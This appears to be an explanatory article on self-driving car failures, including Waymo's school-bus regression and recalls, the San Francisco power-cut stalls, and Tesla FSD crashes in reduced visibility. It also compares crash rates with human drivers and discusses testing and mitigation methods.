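An open-loop test replays a recorded drive and compares the planner's output at each moment with what the human driver did. The recording continues from the human's position regardless of the planner's output. In a closed-loop test, the planner's actions determine its next inputs.

Suppose a planner steers five centimetres too far to the right every half second. In an open-loop test, the program returns the car to the human's path each time, so the error never exceeds five centimetres. In a closed-loop test, the car is a metre off course after ten seconds unless the planner corrects the drift.

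Open-loop scores can also penalise safe driving. If the human driver overtook a parked van and the planner waits behind it, the planner gets a poor score even though both choices were safe. Daniel Dauner and colleagues found in 2023 that a rule-based planner did very well in closed-loop simulation but poorly in open-loop tests. The distance errors in *ControlledShifts* are open-loop measurements, so they don't show how often a car relying on those predictions would crash.

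Closed-loop tests need simulated road users that react realistically. Otherwise, a planner may fail because a simulated driver does something no real driver would do, or pass because the simulated drivers always make room for it.

### Waymo and stopped school buses

In autumn 2025, Waymo's robotaxis began driving past school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing, a situation in which US drivers generally have to stop and wait. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) contains Waymo's explanation. The system had long had a rule against blocking priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release widely deployed in mid-September changed how the system predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the system sometimes classified a car waiting for a bus as blocking it, and the car drove on.

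Waymo knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions. It installed a fix in all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November. The buses and roads had not changed, so a distribution shift in the outside world is a poor explanation. The new release gave the planner different predictions, which triggered an old rule in the wrong situation. This is a regression, an update that breaks something that used to work.

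The fix didn't end the problem. The National Transportation Safety Board's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes a later case. On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin, Texas, correctly stopped for a school bus and sent a remote helper the question, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The helper, in Michigan, wrongly answered "No", which was the immediate cause of the car driving past the bus. Human drivers in five other vehicles also passed it.

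In November 2026, NHTSA began to examine whether Waymo's fix was adequate. The agency said most of the incidents had occurred after the fix, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into 2,895 Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). Waymo says it has received no school-bus citation since March, St-Pierre (2026) reports in *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions liées*. That may reflect a later improvement, but citations cover only violations that someone recorded and pursued.

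### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes send a request for a remote helper to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and wait for the answer. Waymo (2026) told California's utilities regulator that requests rose far above their usual number at about 5 p.m. Answers slowed, and some cars stood still at intersections. Waymo suspended its service at about 5:55 p.m.

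A small excess of requests can cause long waits. If the helpers can answer 10 requests a minute but 12 arrive, after half an hour 60 requests are waiting and a new one waits six minutes.

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo vehicles drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that lasted at least two minutes and met the regulator's definition of a stop in which a car needs outside help. The count includes stops due to traffic, so not all of them involved dark signals. San Francisco reported three events in which driverless cars directly affected the fire department's response.

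The widespread outage changed driving conditions, but the cars' perception didn't fail. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025). The company had introduced the confirmation requests as a precaution during its early deployment. They had worked in smaller outages, but the fleet had since grown too large for them.

The event also shows why counting errors per car can mislead. Human drivers make most mistakes independently, whereas cars with the same software can all stop at once for the same reason. Stanford CIS notes that some of the stalled robotaxis were blocking one another, and that freeing them may require moving particular cars first. Coordinating this is hard for a system that treats each car separately.

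### Tesla in glare, fog and dust

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, is a driver-assistance system, so the driver has to watch the road and take over when necessary. It relies on cameras alone. Tesla began phasing out radar in mid-2021 and added software to detect when the cameras' view had degraded.

NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) lists nine crashes, one of them fatal. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, Tesla's system failed to detect conditions that impaired its view, or gave no alert until immediately before impact. In some, it also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. Tesla began work on an update in June 2024 and later estimated that it might have affected the outcome of three of the nine crashes. NHTSA thinks gaps in Tesla's data could have led to under-reporting.

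Of the cases described here, this one best fits a failure of perception, although glare and fog are fairly common. Outsiders don't know how much of each the training data contained, so they can't tell whether the images were unfamiliar or no longer showed the car ahead. The choice of sensors and the late warnings also matter, because a driver who gets no alert may not know that the system can't see. NHTSA upgraded the investigation in March 2026, and it now covers 3.2 million vehicles, according to S&P Global AutoTechInsight's *NHTSA escalates investigation into Tesla's FSD system over visibility issues*.

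### Floods and roadworks

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car detected water that might be too deep to cross on a road with a 40 mph speed limit, slowed down and drove in anyway. The error was in how the car responded to the water, which it had perceived well enough. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes the same defect, in which the car might slow but not stop for such water on faster roads.

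Unfamiliar scenes played a larger part in a recall over freeway roadworks, described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). In six events in Phoenix in April, Waymo cars failed to recognise ramp-closure signs and drove past them into roadworks. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into closed lanes. Waymo said the cars in the May events had failed to recognise the roadworks, given too much priority to avoiding other hazards, or both, so planning as well as perception may have been at fault.

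NHTSA is also investigating a collision on 23 January 2026 in which a Waymo car struck a child near an elementary school. A collision alone doesn't show that the conditions were unfamiliar to the system.

### Crash rates compared with human drivers

Crash rates put these incidents in context. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver. Waymo compares their crash rates with those of human drivers in the same cities, counting all crashes regardless of who was at fault. The table shows crashes with any reported injury per million miles.

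| City | Miles driven (millions) | Waymo | Human drivers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 |
| San Francisco Bay Area | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 |
| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 |

Overall, Waymo had 82% fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had, and 95% fewer crashes with serious injuries or deaths (about three instead of about 58). The second reduction is less certain because three is a small count, but it is probably at least 85%. Austin and Atlanta, where Waymo has driven the fewest miles, have rates similar to the other three cities. This suggests that a new city need not be much more dangerous once a company has prepared for it.

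The figures for human drivers come from police reports and exclude freeways. Waymo adjusts them for the parts of each city where its cars drive most. It also raises the figure for injury crashes because it assumes 32% of them are never reported to police. Without this increase, the reduction in injury crashes would still be about 74%. Waymo does its own analysis, but its crash counts come from public reports that outsiders can check.

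This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers in their usual operating conditions, but much weaker evidence about unfamiliar ones. Quartz (2026) reports that analysts consider it a limitation that the cars drive only on urban roads Waymo has already mapped. The cars also drive too few miles in rare conditions to measure their crash rate there. If 1% of the miles were in fog, human drivers crashing at their average rate would have had only about 0.6 serious crashes over that distance, so zero serious crashes by Waymo's cars would be almost no evidence that they are safer than humans in fog.

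Crash rates also leave out cases where a car passes a stopped school bus or blocks a fire engine, unless a collision results. Waymo's results can't be applied to Tesla's system, which uses different sensors and relies on a human driver.

### Reducing the risk

**Restricting where and when the cars drive.** The fastest remedy is to narrow the operational design domain (the roads, weather and other conditions a system is meant to handle). Waymo did this on the day of the flood through weather controls and map changes, then began work on a permanent fix. But someone has to recognise the condition in time, which is easier with forecast rain than with a sudden power cut. The restriction must also cover the right cases. After the April events, Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved its response to closures, but the seven Bay Area cars still drove into roadworks in May.

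Restrictions also reduce a company's business. Authorities in Texas asked Waymo to stop driving during school bus pick-up and drop-off times. Waymo declined because it believed its software fixes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The later incidents make that decision look worse.

Developers can search recordings for situations that the system handles badly and add them to the training data. But even a large fleet rarely encounters some situations. In October 2025, Waymo's cars drove about two million miles a week, according to NHTSA. At that rate, an event that occurs once in 10 million miles would happen about every five weeks, and collecting 1,000 examples would take 96 years. Targeted collection therefore suits conditions that are uncommon but not extremely rare, such as roadworks.

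**Simulating rare events.** A simulator can produce a thousand floods in a day or turn off the traffic lights for a whole fleet at once. However, Navarro and colleagues warn that a model may do badly against simulated attackers because they move implausibly, rather than because the model is weak. Simulation also covers only what its designers think of. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025), Philip Koopman, an autonomous vehicle expert at Carnegie Mellon University, argues that after the power cut, regulators should require proof that the cars can handle an earthquake.

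**Remote help.** A remote helper can resolve an isolated case that confuses a car, but helpers can be overwhelmed, as in the power cut, or wrong, as with the January school bus. Waymo now has an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark signals, and it can mark an area as blacked out so that cars there ask less often. This reduces the load on helpers but requires the cars to be right more often on their own. An emergency can also cut the connection between cars and helpers. The San Francisco outage knocked out cellular networks as well as traffic signals, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

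Retraining a model can fix one situation and break another, so developers rerun earlier situations before each release. They need a large set of them to rule out rare failures. If a system passes n independent tests without a failure, its true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n (with 95% confidence). Showing that a car drives past fewer than one in 1,000 stopped school buses therefore takes about 3,000 varied encounters without a failure.

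The definition of a regression also matters. In *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla how it defines the term in its work on poor visibility and whether the definition has changed.

The tests must also run the whole system in a closed loop. The release that caused Waymo's school-bus problem might have passed a test of prediction alone, because the failure arose only when the new predictions interacted with an old planning rule. A simulated school bus could have exposed the problem, but only if the test continued after the car had stopped.
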